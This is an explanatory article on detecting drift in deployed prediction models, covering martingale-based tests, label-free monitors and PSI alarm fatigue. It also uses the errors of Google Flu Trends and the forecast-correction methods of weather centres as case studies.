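Podkopaev and Ramdas also tried the test, with a tolerance of 10%, on a network trained to read clean images of handwritten digits. They blurred the digits, drew zigzags over them or moved them sideways. Only moving the digits was consistently harmful, although a person would probably find that change the least troublesome. They also added fog to photographs at three levels, and only the heaviest consistently did enough damage to trigger an alarm. A detector that monitored only the images could have raised an alarm in all of these cases.

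### Why daily checks do not add false alarms

An ordinary test with a 5% false alarm rate has that rate only for a single check. If a team runs it on a separate batch of data every day for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Rechecking a growing dataset also raises the chance of a false alarm, but by less. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated an ordinary confidence bound that should fail 10% of the time, recomputing it as observations accumulated. The share of runs in which it had failed at least once soon passed 10%. Dividing the 10% among all the planned checks keeps the overall failure rate within 10%, but it makes the bounds much wider, so real changes take longer to detect.

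The solution uses bounds that hold at all times at once, and a bet shows how this is possible. Suppose a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and, at each prediction, bets that the model's error rate is above 10%. A wrong prediction multiplies the gambler's money by 2.8 and a correct one multiplies it by 0.8. If the error rate is exactly 10%, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.

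In a fair game, a gambler who starts with 1 unit has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100 units. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching 100 would finish with more than 1 unit on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The mathematician Jean Ville published the general result in 1939. The 1% limit covers every check the team will make. If the error rate is really 20%, the gambler's money grows by about 2.8% per prediction and typically reaches 100 units after about 170 predictions.

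To turn this into a lower bound, the software runs a similar bet against every possible error rate. At any moment, it rules out the rates against which the gambler has won too much, and the bound is the lowest remaining rate.

The guarantee requires errors of limited size, a condition that yes/no predictions meet but financial losses may not. It also requires outcomes to be independent of one another, so long runs of related errors could break it. If a team tests only some of the cases, those cases need to be a fair sample of the rest.

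The simplest version also averages over all outcomes since launch, which dilutes new errors much as in DDM. Suppose the model above makes 10,000 predictions at 10% error before its error jumps to 30%. The alarm then comes after more than 7,000 further outcomes instead of 120. Podkopaev and Ramdas address this by starting a new test at every prediction and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. This replaces the lifetime guarantee with a weaker one, a minimum average time between false alarms.

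### Betting against "nothing has changed"

A conformal test martingale uses the same betting idea to test a broader claim, that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. A martingale is a process that behaves like a gambler's wealth in a fair game. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed the method, which doesn't require the user to set an acceptable level of error.

The software scores how unusual each case is, usually by the size of its residual, and ranks the new score among the old ones. If only four of 99 old cases had a larger residual than the new one, the new case is among the five most unusual of 100, and its p-value is about 0.05. As long as nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and nobody can expect to make money by betting on them.

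A gambler who suspects that the errors have grown bets on small p-values. One simple bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 − p, so a p-value of 0.05 multiplies it by 1.45 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If the p-values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the average multiplier is 1. Thirteen p-values of 0.05 in a row would multiply the money by more than 100. If the alarm is raised when the money reaches 100 times its starting amount, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

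This method raises an alarm at any change it can detect, even a harmless one. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the hospital starts to see more young adults, who are well represented in the training data and easier to predict, the residuals shrink. An ordinary martingale would eventually raise an alarm even though the model's predictions had improved.

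WATCH deals with this by reweighting the old cases. If young adults are now three times as common, each young adult in the reference data counts three times as much in the ranking. A classifier that learns to tell new inputs from old ones supplies the weights. A second martingale watches only the inputs, and the reweighting starts when that martingale detects a shift. Together the two suggest what kind of change has happened:

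| Input monitor | Main monitor | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Quiet | No detectable change |
| Alarm | Quiet | Mild input shift, which reweighting can handle |
| Alarm | Alarm | Inputs have moved too far from the reference data |
| Quiet | Alarm | Concept drift |

Both monitors would also go off if the inputs and their relation to the outcome changed together, so the third row is less certain than the fourth.

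Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on a US survey of medical spending, with a harmless shift in the inputs after the 500th of 3,000 cases. The model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, as intended. The ordinary martingale raised unnecessary alarms, but WATCH raised none. They also brightened photographs by increasing amounts. WATCH tolerated mild and moderate brightening and raised an alarm at the most severe level, when only 30% of the images were still clean.

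They then introduced concept drift into three datasets and compared WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's test by average delay, in number of cases.

| Dataset | WATCH, lifetime guarantee | Podkopaev and Ramdas, lifetime guarantee | WATCH, repeated alarms | Podkopaev and Ramdas, repeated alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

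With a lifetime false alarm rate of 1%, WATCH was more than three times as fast as Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. In the version that allows repeated alarms, with an average of at least 20,000 cases between false alarms, the two were about equally fast on the bike hire data and close on the medical spending data. Part of WATCH's advantage is that it needs less evidence, since a martingale can raise an alarm once the errors look different, whereas the other test has to establish that the error has risen.

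WATCH's guarantee also depends on conditions that real data may not meet. The estimated weights have to be right. Prinster and colleagues also corrected their theory to add a condition missing from early versions, that a new case may depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. A series in which each value depends on the one just before it, such as weekly sales, breaks this condition. WATCH's main monitor also needs outcomes, so late outcomes delay any alarm about concept drift. Only the monitor of the inputs can work without them.

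### A head-to-head test on real and virtual drift

Oda proposes a different way to separate concept drift from input shift. The method uses two classifiers to distinguish old cases from recent ones, one based only on the inputs and the other on both the inputs and the outcome. If the first classifier can distinguish them, the inputs have shifted. If the second does better than the first, there is concept drift.

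Oda tested this on streams of 20,000 artificial records with a change halfway through, and on streams with no change. In the SEA stream, the threshold between two classes moved, and in the STAGGER stream, a new rule replaced the old one. In a third stream, only the inputs shifted. Oda ran each kind 10 times.

| Method | False alarm rate | Share of changes missed | Correct type, when detected | Delay in records |
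|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDM | 65% | 5% | 50% | 21–660 |
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% on SEA | 50% | 56–5,320 |
| D3, inputs only | 0% | 100% of concept drift | 50% | 1,000 |
| WATCH, Oda's version | 20% | 60% on SEA | 100% | 34–5,506 |
| Oda's two classifiers | 0% | 0% | 100% | 500–1,650 |

DDM and ADWIN do not identify the type of drift, so Oda counted each of their alarms as a signal to retrain, which is the right response only to concept drift. WATCH detected sharp changes much faster than Oda's method. It detected the new STAGGER rule within 34 to 51 records, while Oda's method usually needs about a full window of data. But WATCH missed three of five SEA changes, and in two of five streams with no change, it raised an alarm at every threshold Oda tried, up to 10,000. Oda attributes these false alarms to unstable weights.

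These results favour Oda's method, but Oda also designed the test and wrote the version of WATCH used in it. WATCH's figures for the SEA changes come from only five runs, and the benchmark's scores don't count adaptation to mild shifts, which WATCH was built for. Zero false alarms in 40 runs is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

In Oda's comparison of responses, the gain from retraining depended on the type of change. On STAGGER, retraining raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2%. On the pure input shift, it used 2,000 new outcomes and raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. The second retraining would be a poor use of money in a business where every outcome takes an investigator's time.

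### Estimating errors that nobody has observed

When outcomes will not come soon enough, a team can train a second model to predict the first model's errors. The second model learns from labelled cases in the reference period and afterwards needs only the inputs. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) feed these predicted errors into a version of Podkopaev and Ramdas's test.

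Estimating the first model's errors can be easier than it sounds, because the second model doesn't have to predict the right answer, only identify the kinds of case where the first model tends to go wrong. Even so, the error estimators were poor, explaining less than 30% of the variation in the errors in most of the experiments. Using their estimates directly in the test in place of real errors therefore worked badly.

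Amoukou and colleagues count suspicious cases instead of averaging the estimated errors. One threshold defines a large true error, and another defines the estimated error above which a case is suspicious. They search for a pair of thresholds at which at most 20% of suspicious cases turn out to have small true errors, then track the share of suspicious cases after deployment.

Suppose 10% of cases in the reference period are suspicious: 8% have large errors and 2% are harmless. Later, 18% of cases are suspicious. If the harmless share is still at most 2%, at least 16% of cases now have large errors, twice the 8% measured before. The test raises an alarm if the increase is large enough after allowing for sampling error.

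The guarantee against false alarms depends on that assumption. Amoukou and colleagues found that it held only about half the time in their experiments. When it failed, the harmless share had usually risen by less than one percentage point, so they consider the effect on false alarms small.

One of their tests used celebrity photographs and an image classifier that did badly on men with blond hair because it relied on a misleading correlation. After about 5,000 pictures, the share of blond men increased sharply. The counting method detected the change almost as quickly as a version that saw the true errors, while averaging the estimates took much longer. The error estimator was trained on labelled photographs from the same collection, so it could learn about this weakness in advance. An estimator that had never seen blond men would have had less information for predicting these errors.

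They also created thousands of artificial shifts in four tables of data on house prices, bike hire, credit and health. The counting method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the estimates detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

Natural shifts were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained a model for each US state on 2014 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied each model to other states and later years. The counting method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, while averaging detected 1%. About 2% of the counting method's alarms were false. Because it missed about half of the harmful shifts, the absence of an alarm was weak evidence that no harmful shift had occurred.

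### Disagreement among models

Another substitute for outcomes is disagreement among models that fit the old data about equally well. Suppose a hospital trains a model mostly on patients over 50. Many slightly different versions would fit those patients and mostly agree about new patients over 50. The data include few 20-year-olds, so the versions are more likely to disagree about them. A rise in disagreement suggests that the model is now making predictions that its training data did little to constrain.

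*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring method called D3M. Retraining a large network many times would take a lot of computation, so D3M varies only the network's last layer. It learns a range of plausible settings for that layer, draws many versions from the range and counts how often each disagrees with the main model on a batch of cases. The monitor keeps the highest disagreement rate.

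The monitor repeats this on many batches drawn from held-out reference data to establish the normal range. If the highest rate stays below 6% in 95% of those batches, a new batch with a highest rate of 9% triggers an alarm. The monitor does not need to keep the training data, which is useful when the data are patient records.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on heart disease records from several hospitals, everyday photographs and microscope images of lymph nodes. They also used a large set of records from general internal medicine wards, where the task was to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days. They report few false alarms when a shift was harmless, and detection rates competitive with established methods when it was harmful. The 14-day task is good for evaluation because researchers know within two weeks whether a prediction was right. A monitor that doesn't need outcomes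 would be more valuable for predictions that take years to resolve, but checking whether its alarms were justified is much harder in those cases.

D3M's user sets a false alarm rate for each batch. With a 5% rate and one batch a day, a team can expect about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas's lifetime guarantee is much stronger, but it requires true outcomes.

### When the inputs stay the same

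Estimated errors and disagreement are both calculated from the inputs, so neither can detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. The input-only detector that scored zero on relabelling has the same limitation.

Solozobov demonstrates this with 590,540 online card payments, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. The monitors tracked the distribution of the model's scores, the distributions of 52 inputs and the model's uncertainty. When Solozobov added random noise to three of the inputs, the monitors detected the shift in every 30-day period. Solozobov then left the inputs alone and relabelled a growing share of the fraudulent payments as legitimate, until the recorded fraud rate fell to 0.2%. Every monitor gave exactly the same readings as it did without the relabelling.

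Solozobov did not test an error estimator or a disagreement monitor, and the model was deliberately simple. But the result follows from the design of the experiment, and the same reasoning applies to any monitor that uses only inputs and predictions. This includes commercial software that estimates accuracy from the model's own probabilities, a common shortcut. If a model gives 100 predictions a 90% chance each, the software estimates that 90 of them are right. That works while the model is well calibrated, but when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, the probabilities stop being accurate and the estimate usually becomes too optimistic.

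Many real changes affect both the inputs and the relation between inputs and outcomes. Oda analysed a stream of insect data with five documented changes and found that each altered both, so a monitor without outcomes would have had a change in the inputs to detect. Fraud is harder to monitor this way, because fraudsters have a reason to make their payments look like everyone else's.

Investigators can obtain some outcomes early by checking a random sample of payments. If they check 50 a day, they will have the 120 outcomes in the earlier example within three days instead of four months. The sample has to be random because checking only flagged payments would again miss the fraud that the model does not recognise. For rare events like fraud, a purely random sample contains few cases, so the audit has to be larger or run for longer.

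### What teams track, and how many alarms they can stand

Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 academic publications and 36 other sources, such as company blogs and tool documentation, in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. Their figures describe what people write about monitoring, which may differ from what teams do. Model performance and shifts in the input data were among the most commonly monitored items in both groups. Input shift made up 26% of the monitored items in the non-academic sources and 18% in the academic ones. Many publications also covered practical matters such as response time, but only one covered business value.

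Since outcomes are often missing, teams use input shift as a stand-in for performance. In financial services, Solozobov reports, the most common measure is the population stability index, or PSI. It sorts an input into bins, compares the share of cases in each bin now with the share in the reference period, and adds up

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

over the bins. Many teams raise an alarm at 0.2. The threshold is a convention and comes with no known error rate.

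With ten bins and a batch of 50 cases, the population stability index (PSI) averages about 0.18 by chance alone. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on one census dataset with 14 inputs, drawing each day's batch from the reference data so that every alarm was false. PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on about 12 days with 150, on fewer than 2 with 200, and on none with 300 or more.

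This is a small study, with five repetitions on one dataset, and some of its figures are puzzling. Singh writes that a stricter threshold for multiple tests greatly reduced false alarms, but the tables give identical counts with and without it. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard comparison of two distributions, raised an alarm on fewer than one day in 30, although a 5% test run once a day should do so on about 1.5 days in 30. The sharp effect of batch size on PSI is more believable because it agrees with the arithmetic. MMD, a method that had raised hardly any false alarms, never detected the change when Singh gradually raised the ages in the data by up to 20 years.

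A team with 20 models and 14 inputs each, testing every input daily at the 5% level, would get about 14 false alarms a day. Engineers who receive that many alerts start to ignore them or switch them off, which is known as alarm fatigue. Only one of the 136 publications in Naveed and colleagues' review aimed to prevent it.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides monitoring into six areas: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure holds up, how people use and understand it, security, compliance with rules, and effects on society. Tracking prediction errors belongs to the first area. The paper focuses on generative AI and draws on 87 papers and three NIST workshops with about 200 outside experts.

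Rao and colleagues found that good practice and even shared terminology are still at an early stage. They list detecting drift as a challenge and how often to check as an open question. Tests with a lifetime guarantee on false alarms let a team check as often as it likes without adding more of them. How quickly the team learns of a change then depends mainly on how soon the outcomes come in.

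## Google Flu Trends and the pattern in its errors

From 2008 to 2015, Google Flu Trends estimated how much flu was going around from people's Google searches. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published official figures about two weeks after each estimate, so anyone could check them. From 2011 to 2013 the errors followed patterns that a forecaster could have used to correct the estimates.

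### How Google built the system

Google Flu Trends estimated the percentage of doctor visits by patients with flu-like symptoms, a figure CDC collects from a network of practices. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) describe the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*. They took the 50 million most common search queries in the United States and calculated each query's weekly share of all searches in each region. They had 128 weeks of CDC figures for each of nine regions, or 1,152 data points. They fitted a small model for every query in every region, 450 million in all, and kept the 45 queries that best matched the CDC figures.

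The combined share of those 45 queries, Q, was the only input to the final model:

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q)

P is the percentage of doctor visits for flu-like illness, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. Google fitted β₀ and β₁ once, on data up to 2007. Over 42 later weeks in each region, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC figures.

Correlation was a weak test of Google Flu Trends because, as Doornik (2010) points out in *Improving the Timeliness of Data on Influenza-like Illnesses using Google Search Data*, two series can be far apart and still be highly correlated. If every estimate were exactly double the official figure, the correlation would be 1. Doornik found long periods in which the errors were all in the same direction. Google Flu Trends had underestimated most winter peaks, overestimated flu in late 2008 and then missed the arrival of H1N1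 "swine flu" in April 2009.

Google released a new version in September 2009. It used data from the beginning of the pandemic, according to *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011). That version made the system's best-known mistake when it estimated that 10.56% of doctor visits in the week starting 13 January 2013 were for flu-like illness. The official figure was 4.52%. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports that this version also placed the peak of that season three weeks late.

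### Why the errors were not noise

In *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (2014), Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues argue that the trouble began well before that winter. Between 21 August 2011 and 1 September 2013, the estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. Each week's error also predicted the next week's, and the errors varied with the season.

Of the 108 estimates, 100 were too high. If the errors had been independent noise around a correct level, about 54 would have been too high, give or take about 5, so the level was wrong. The model assumed that a given share of flu searches always corresponds to the same share of doctor visits. By 2011 people were making more flu searches for each visit, and a model with fixed parameters could not adjust.

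Official figures arrive two weeks late, so an estimate for this week is in effect a two-week-ahead forecast, and even the best such forecast can have related errors in neighbouring weeks. But errors that are two or more weeks old are already known, so they should not help to predict the current one, as they did with Google Flu Trends. The wrong assumption was that search data made the latest official figures unnecessary.

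A seasonal pattern in the errors is suspicious because the date is known in advance and could have been used to predict them. Some seasonal variation in their size could be harmless, since errors may grow when there is more flu. A seasonal change in their direction is more concerning because it suggests that the relation between searches and doctor visits varies over the year, while the model treated it as constant.

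### Subtracting the predictable part

A forecaster can remove much of this kind of error without knowing its cause. In the invented series below, all figures are percentages of doctor visits. Official figures arrive two weeks late, so the forecaster corrects each week's estimate by adding the residual from two weeks earlier.

| Week | Estimate | Official figure | Residual | Corrected estimate | Remaining residual |
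|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.0 | −0.6 | | |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.3 | −0.7 | | |
| 3 | 3.5 | 2.6 | −0.9 | 2.9 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 3.1 | −1.0 | 3.4 | −0.3 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 3.5 | −1.1 | 3.7 | −0.2 |
| 6 | 4.9 | 3.7 | −1.2 | 3.9 | −0.2 |
| 7 | 4.5 | 3.4 | −1.1 | 3.4 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 3.9 | 3.0 | −0.9 | 2.7 | +0.3 |

The correction reduces the average size of the error over weeks 3 to 8 from 1.03 to 0.22. The remaining errors follow a pattern, with the corrected estimates too high while flu is rising and too low once it is falling. The original estimates are about 30% too high throughout, so subtracting a fixed number of points is the wrong correction. Multiplying each estimate by the latest known ratio of official figure to estimate reduces the average size of the error to 0.05.

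Doornik applied nearly this correction to the real system, working with logits, which for small percentages is close to using ratios. The correction reduced the original model's root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) from 0.58 to 0.38 points in 2007–08 and from 0.62 to 0.38 in 2008–09. It also improved the September 2009 version in 2008–09, but made it slightly worse in 2007–08, with an error of 0.38 instead of 0.33.

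Correcting by the full amount of an old error can backfire because it also adds that week's noise to the new estimate. If the errors average zero and have a correlation of ρ with those two weeks earlier, the correction multiplies the average squared error by 2(1 − ρ), so it helps only when ρ is above 0.5. A safer method is to let a regression decide how much of the old errors to remove. Lazer and colleagues used this one:

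fluₜ = α + β₁Gₜ + β₂fluₜ₋₂ + β₃(Gₜ₋₂ − fluₜ₋₂) + β₄(Gₜ₋₃ − fluₜ₋₃) + a term for the week of the year

Here flu is the official figure and G is Google's estimate, so the two brackets hold the errors from two and three weeks ago.

The same researchers compared three sets of estimates on weeks that they had not used for fitting. The mean absolute error, which is the average size of the errors regardless of direction, was 0.486 percentage points for Google Flu Trends, 0.311 for a model that used only lagged official figures and the time of year, and 0.232 for a model that also used Google's estimates and their past errors. All the differences were statistically significant. Old official figures were therefore a better guide to current flu than Google's estimates, but the searches contained useful information, since adding Google's estimates and their past errors reduced the official-data model's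 error by about a quarter.

### Media panic, search changes or overfitting

*Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues, 2013), Google's own account of the errors, suggests that heavy news coverage of the 2012–13 flu season led worried people to search for flu. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned in 2009 that panic among healthy people could inflate the estimates. Google already had software to remove sudden jumps in searches, but its engineers had designed it for news spikes, which usually last three to seven days, and it did not catch a surge that lasted all season.

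Media coverage cannot easily explain the overestimate in the previous season. In the first week of 2012, Google's estimate was 2.86%, about 65% higher than the official figure of 1.74%. Few people noticed because there was little flu and the gap was only about one percentage point. Lazer and colleagues add that the 2009 version had performed relatively well during the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the swine flu pandemic, when coverage was also intense. This argument is weaker than it looks, because Google built that version partly on data from the pandemic.

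Lazer and colleagues think changes to the search engine are a more likely cause. Google announced in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Either change could produce more flu searches from the same number of sick people, which would be a case of concept drift. The timing fits, and searches for flu treatments and for ways to tell flu from a cold rose and fell with the system's errors. This evidence is circumstantial because Google never published the 45 queries, so outsiders could not test whether those searches had increased.

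Overfitting, where a model matches accidents in its training data, was a danger from the start. If one in 10,000 unrelated queries happened to follow the flu figures, 50 million queries would produce 5,000 false matches. The 1,152 data points covered only four winters, and the later test weeks added just one more, so a query that followed winter instead of flu would have passed every test. Queries about high school basketball ranked in the top 100, and "oscar nominations" was 81st. Ginsberg and colleagues kept only the top 45 queries, because that number gave the best fit on held-out data and none of those queries was obviously unrelated to flu.

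Reliance on winter cues would explain why the system missed a flu outbreak in spring 2009, but it is a poor explanation for two years of overestimates that included summers.

The errors alone were not enough to tell a media panic from a change to the search engine, because both increase the number of flu searches per patient and can keep estimates too high for weeks. Counts for individual queries might have distinguished the two. A change to the search engine should raise particular queries from a particular date and keep them high in weeks with no flu news, while the effect of a panic should fade with the coverage. Only Google had those counts, and it kept the list of queries secret because searches for one of them had jumped after a newspaper printed it.

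### Google's 2013 revision

Copeland and colleagues announced that the system would use a measure of news coverage to dampen surges in searches. It would also give each query its own weight instead of adding all the queries together. The weights would come from Elastic Net, a method that shrinks the weights of unhelpful queries.

For the week starting 13 January 2013, refitting the old model on data up to 2012 lowered the estimate from 10.56% to 8.21%, and Elastic Net lowered it to 5.82%. The official figure was 4.52%. Refitting the old model before the season began would therefore have removed more than a third of that week's error. Copeland and colleagues say Google had not updated the model every year because the 2009 version had performed well. In a later Google post, *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, Stefansen (2014) instead says the original model was retrained once a year.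 In both accounts, the model did not learn from official figures during a season.

The revision made the errors smaller, but their pattern remained. Lazer and colleagues found that the estimates were too high in 23 of the next 31 weeks, and that the peak was about 30% above CDC's. The errors were still autocorrelated nationally and in nine of ten regions. The mean absolute error was 0.211 points, and a model that added official figures, past errors and the time of year reduced it to 0.085. That improvement was not statistically significant on 30 weeks of national data, but it was significant across the regions.

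For the six weeks covered by both versions, the new estimates averaged 12.4% lower than the old ones and had a correlation of 0.96 with them. Google may have improved how the system related searches to illness, or it may just have lowered all the estimates. From the 2014–15 season the system incorporated official figures as they appeared, and Google closed it in 2015.

### ARGO and weekly re-estimation

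Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, presented a model that re-estimates its weights every week. It built on a method by Santillana (2014) that already updated itself weekly from CDC data. ARGO's equation is

yₜ = μ + Σ αⱼ yₜ₋ⱼ + Σ βᵢ Xᵢ,ₜ

where y is the logit of the official figure, j runs over the previous 52 weeks, and X is the logarithm of the search volume for each of 100 queries. The two sums let the model use the season and the recent level of flu as well as searches.

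Each week, ARGO refits all 152 weights on the latest 104 weeks of data. That is too little data to estimate so many weights in the ordinary way, so the fitting penalizes each weight in proportion to its size, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. On average, ARGO used only 14 of the 100 queries. If a query becomes misleading, its weight shrinks over the next refits because of the recent errors it caused.

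Yang and colleagues tested ARGO on past data from March 2009 to July 2015. The table gives each method's root mean squared error divided by the error from repeating the previous week's official figure, so values below 1 are better than that baseline.

| Method | Whole period | 2009 pandemic | 2012–13 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Google Flu Trends | 2.22 | 0.77 | 4.45 | 0.70 |
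| Official figures from the last three weeks | 0.96 | 0.81 | 1.19 | 0.93 |
| Those figures plus Google Flu Trends | 0.91 | 0.58 | 1.28 | 0.91 |

Yang and colleagues refitted the combined model in the bottom row every week too, but it still did worse in 2012–13 than the official figures alone. It used Google's estimate as a single number, so it could not drop the queries that had gone wrong and keep the others.

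ARGO still made large errors when something changed abruptly. In the first week of the 2009 outbreak, it gave too much weight to past flu seasons and underestimated flu activity, then corrected this a week later by giving more weight to search data. In 2012–13 it placed the peak one week late, compared with about four weeks for Google Flu Trends by the same measure. In 2011–12 it followed week-to-week changes less closely than Google Flu Trends, though its estimates of the level were much better. The test assumed that the previous week's official figure was always available, which is optimistic when reports take one to three weeks. Using CDC's original figures instead of the revised ones made almost no difference to ARGO's accuracy.

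The CDC's first releases can also be wrong, because some practices report late. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, compared Google's estimates and the first releases with the final figures. Outside 2012–13, Google's average squared error was about 2.5 times that of the first releases, a smaller gap than the system's reputation suggests. Correcting Google's estimates with the previous three weeks of data cut their squared error by 44% overall and by 89% in 2012–13, but the corrected estimates for 2012–13 were still less accurate than estimates from official figures alone.

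### Flu forecasting in 2025 and 2026

CDC now collects forecasts through a programme called FluSight. About 30 academic and industry teams predict flu hospital admissions for the current week and the next three, and CDC publishes the median of their forecasts. The forecasts are ranges with stated probabilities, so their calibration is easy to check. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 95% ranges of the combined national forecast contained the outcome only 81% of the time in 2022–23 and 92% in 2024–25.

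Frutos and colleagues also tested whether CDC should give more weight to teams with smaller recent errors. They scored each team on its last two, four or six weeks, then used the scores to weight a mean or median of the teams' forecasts. In 2024–25 a mean weighted by the last two weeks had a 20% lower error score nationally than the unweighted median, but in 2022–23 its score was 2.3 times as high as the median's. The best combination was a weighted one every season, but a different one each time, so they suggest that the unweighted median may be the better choice for now.

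Past errors are a less reliable guide here than they were with Google Flu Trends, because the best teams change from week to week and their models change between seasons. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) describes a model that ranked 24th of 27 on its average score in 2023–24 and first of 36 in 2024–25, after its developers refined the algorithm and the training data.

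CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) covers the most recent full season. Shamsi (2026) reports in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* that Google's model was the best at forecasting hospital admissions. Forecast ranges remain wide. IBTimes Australia's *Flu Cases Surge Across US as CDC Data Shows Hospitalizations Jump* gives 13,682 admissions for the week ending 21 November 2026 and a FluSight forecast of 10,900 to 41,400 for the week ending 12 December.

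Forecasters still use search data. In Wales, the public health service forecast hospital admissions for respiratory infections during the 2025–26 season from Google searches, visits to a health website and laboratory tests. *Can Web Searches and PCR Tests Predict Hospital Admissions* (Wilmes, Tennant and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of models for each source, using data from 1 to 28 days earlier, with more weight on the models that had performed better. The forecasts were generally accurate but got worse at the start of the flu season, and Wilmes and colleagues name media coverage as a possible reason.

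## How weather centres learn from forecast errors

Weather centres use their forecast errors to make corrections every day, whereas Google Flu Trends, for most of the years it ran, made no such corrections during a season. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which European states run jointly, checks a short forecast against millions of measurements in each cycle and uses the differences to set the starting point of the next forecast.

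### One forecast cycle

A weather model calculates tomorrow's weather from today's, so it needs an estimate of the current temperature, wind, humidity and pressure all over the globe. Measurements alone cannot supply this because they have gaps and errors. ECMWF therefore combines them with a short forecast from the previous cycle, which forecasters call the background. The cycle has five steps:

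1. The model runs forward from the last estimate to produce the short forecast.
2. Software calculates what each instrument should have measured if the short forecast were right. This is simple for a thermometer. A satellite measures radiation, so the software has to calculate how much radiation such an atmosphere would send into space.
3. The software subtracts this value from the real measurement. The difference is the innovation.
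4. A method called 4D-Var searches for the state of the atmosphere that best fits both the short forecast and the measurements. This state is the analysis, and the change from the short forecast to the analysis is the increment.
5. The model starts from the analysis and produces the forecast for the coming days, along with the short forecast for the next cycle.

ECMWF's *Assimilation methods* describes the combination of forecast and measurements as a weighted average, with weights that depend on the typical errors of each. Isaksen (2013), in *Data assimilation at ECMWF*, reports that ECMWF used 11 to 13 million measurements twice a day to correct the 80 million variables of the model's atmosphere, and that this took as much computing power as the ten-day forecast.

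For the midnight analysis, ECMWF uses measurements taken between 21:00 and 03:00 UTC, starts computing at around 04:00 and needs about an hour. Many measurements arrive too late for this analysis, so ECMWF waits until four hours after the end of the measurement period to run a second one. The second analysis is more accurate, and ECMWF uses it to start the short forecast for the next cycle.

### The Kalman filter with one variable

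The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, shows how the weights work. Suppose a filter tracks one temperature. The forecast is x with error variance P, and the thermometer reads y with error variance R. The filter calculates:

- the innovation, d = y − x
- the expected innovation variance, S = P + R
- the gain, K = P / S
- the analysis, x + K·d, with error variance (1 − K)·P

The gain is the fraction of the innovation that the filter adds to the forecast. If the forecast is 10 degrees with variance 4 and the thermometer reads 13 with variance 1, the innovation is +3 and the gain is 4/5, or 0.8. The analysis is 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 12.4 degrees, with variance 0.8, so it is more accurate than either the forecast or the thermometer.

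The filter then needs a variance for the next forecast. In the simplest case, the forecast is that the temperature will stay the same, and its variance is the analysis variance plus Q, an allowance for the error that builds up during one cycle. Someone has to choose Q. The innovations can show that Q is wrong, but the variance calculation can't, because it never uses the measured temperatures.

### Checking the filter's confidence

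If P and R are right, the squared innovations should average S, so d²/S should average 1. An average well above 1 means that the filter is underestimating its uncertainty, and one well below 1 means that the estimate is too high.

Suppose the true forecast variance is 4 and the sensor variance is 1, but the filter uses a forecast variance of 0.25. Its predicted innovation variance is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The actual innovation variance is 4 + 1 = 5, so the average of d²/S is 5/1.25 = 4.

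The overconfidence makes the analysis much worse. The gain is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 instead of 0.8, so the filter accepts only a fifth of each innovation. The filter calculates an analysis variance of 0.2, but the true variance is 0.8² × 4 + 0.2² × 1 = 2.6, which is 13 times as large.

A filter gets into this state if Q is too small. With Q at 0.05, the filter's forecast variance settles at 0.25. If the error added in each cycle actually has a variance of 1.4, the true forecast variance settles at 4. Setting Q to 1.4 would bring the true forecast variance down to about 2.1.

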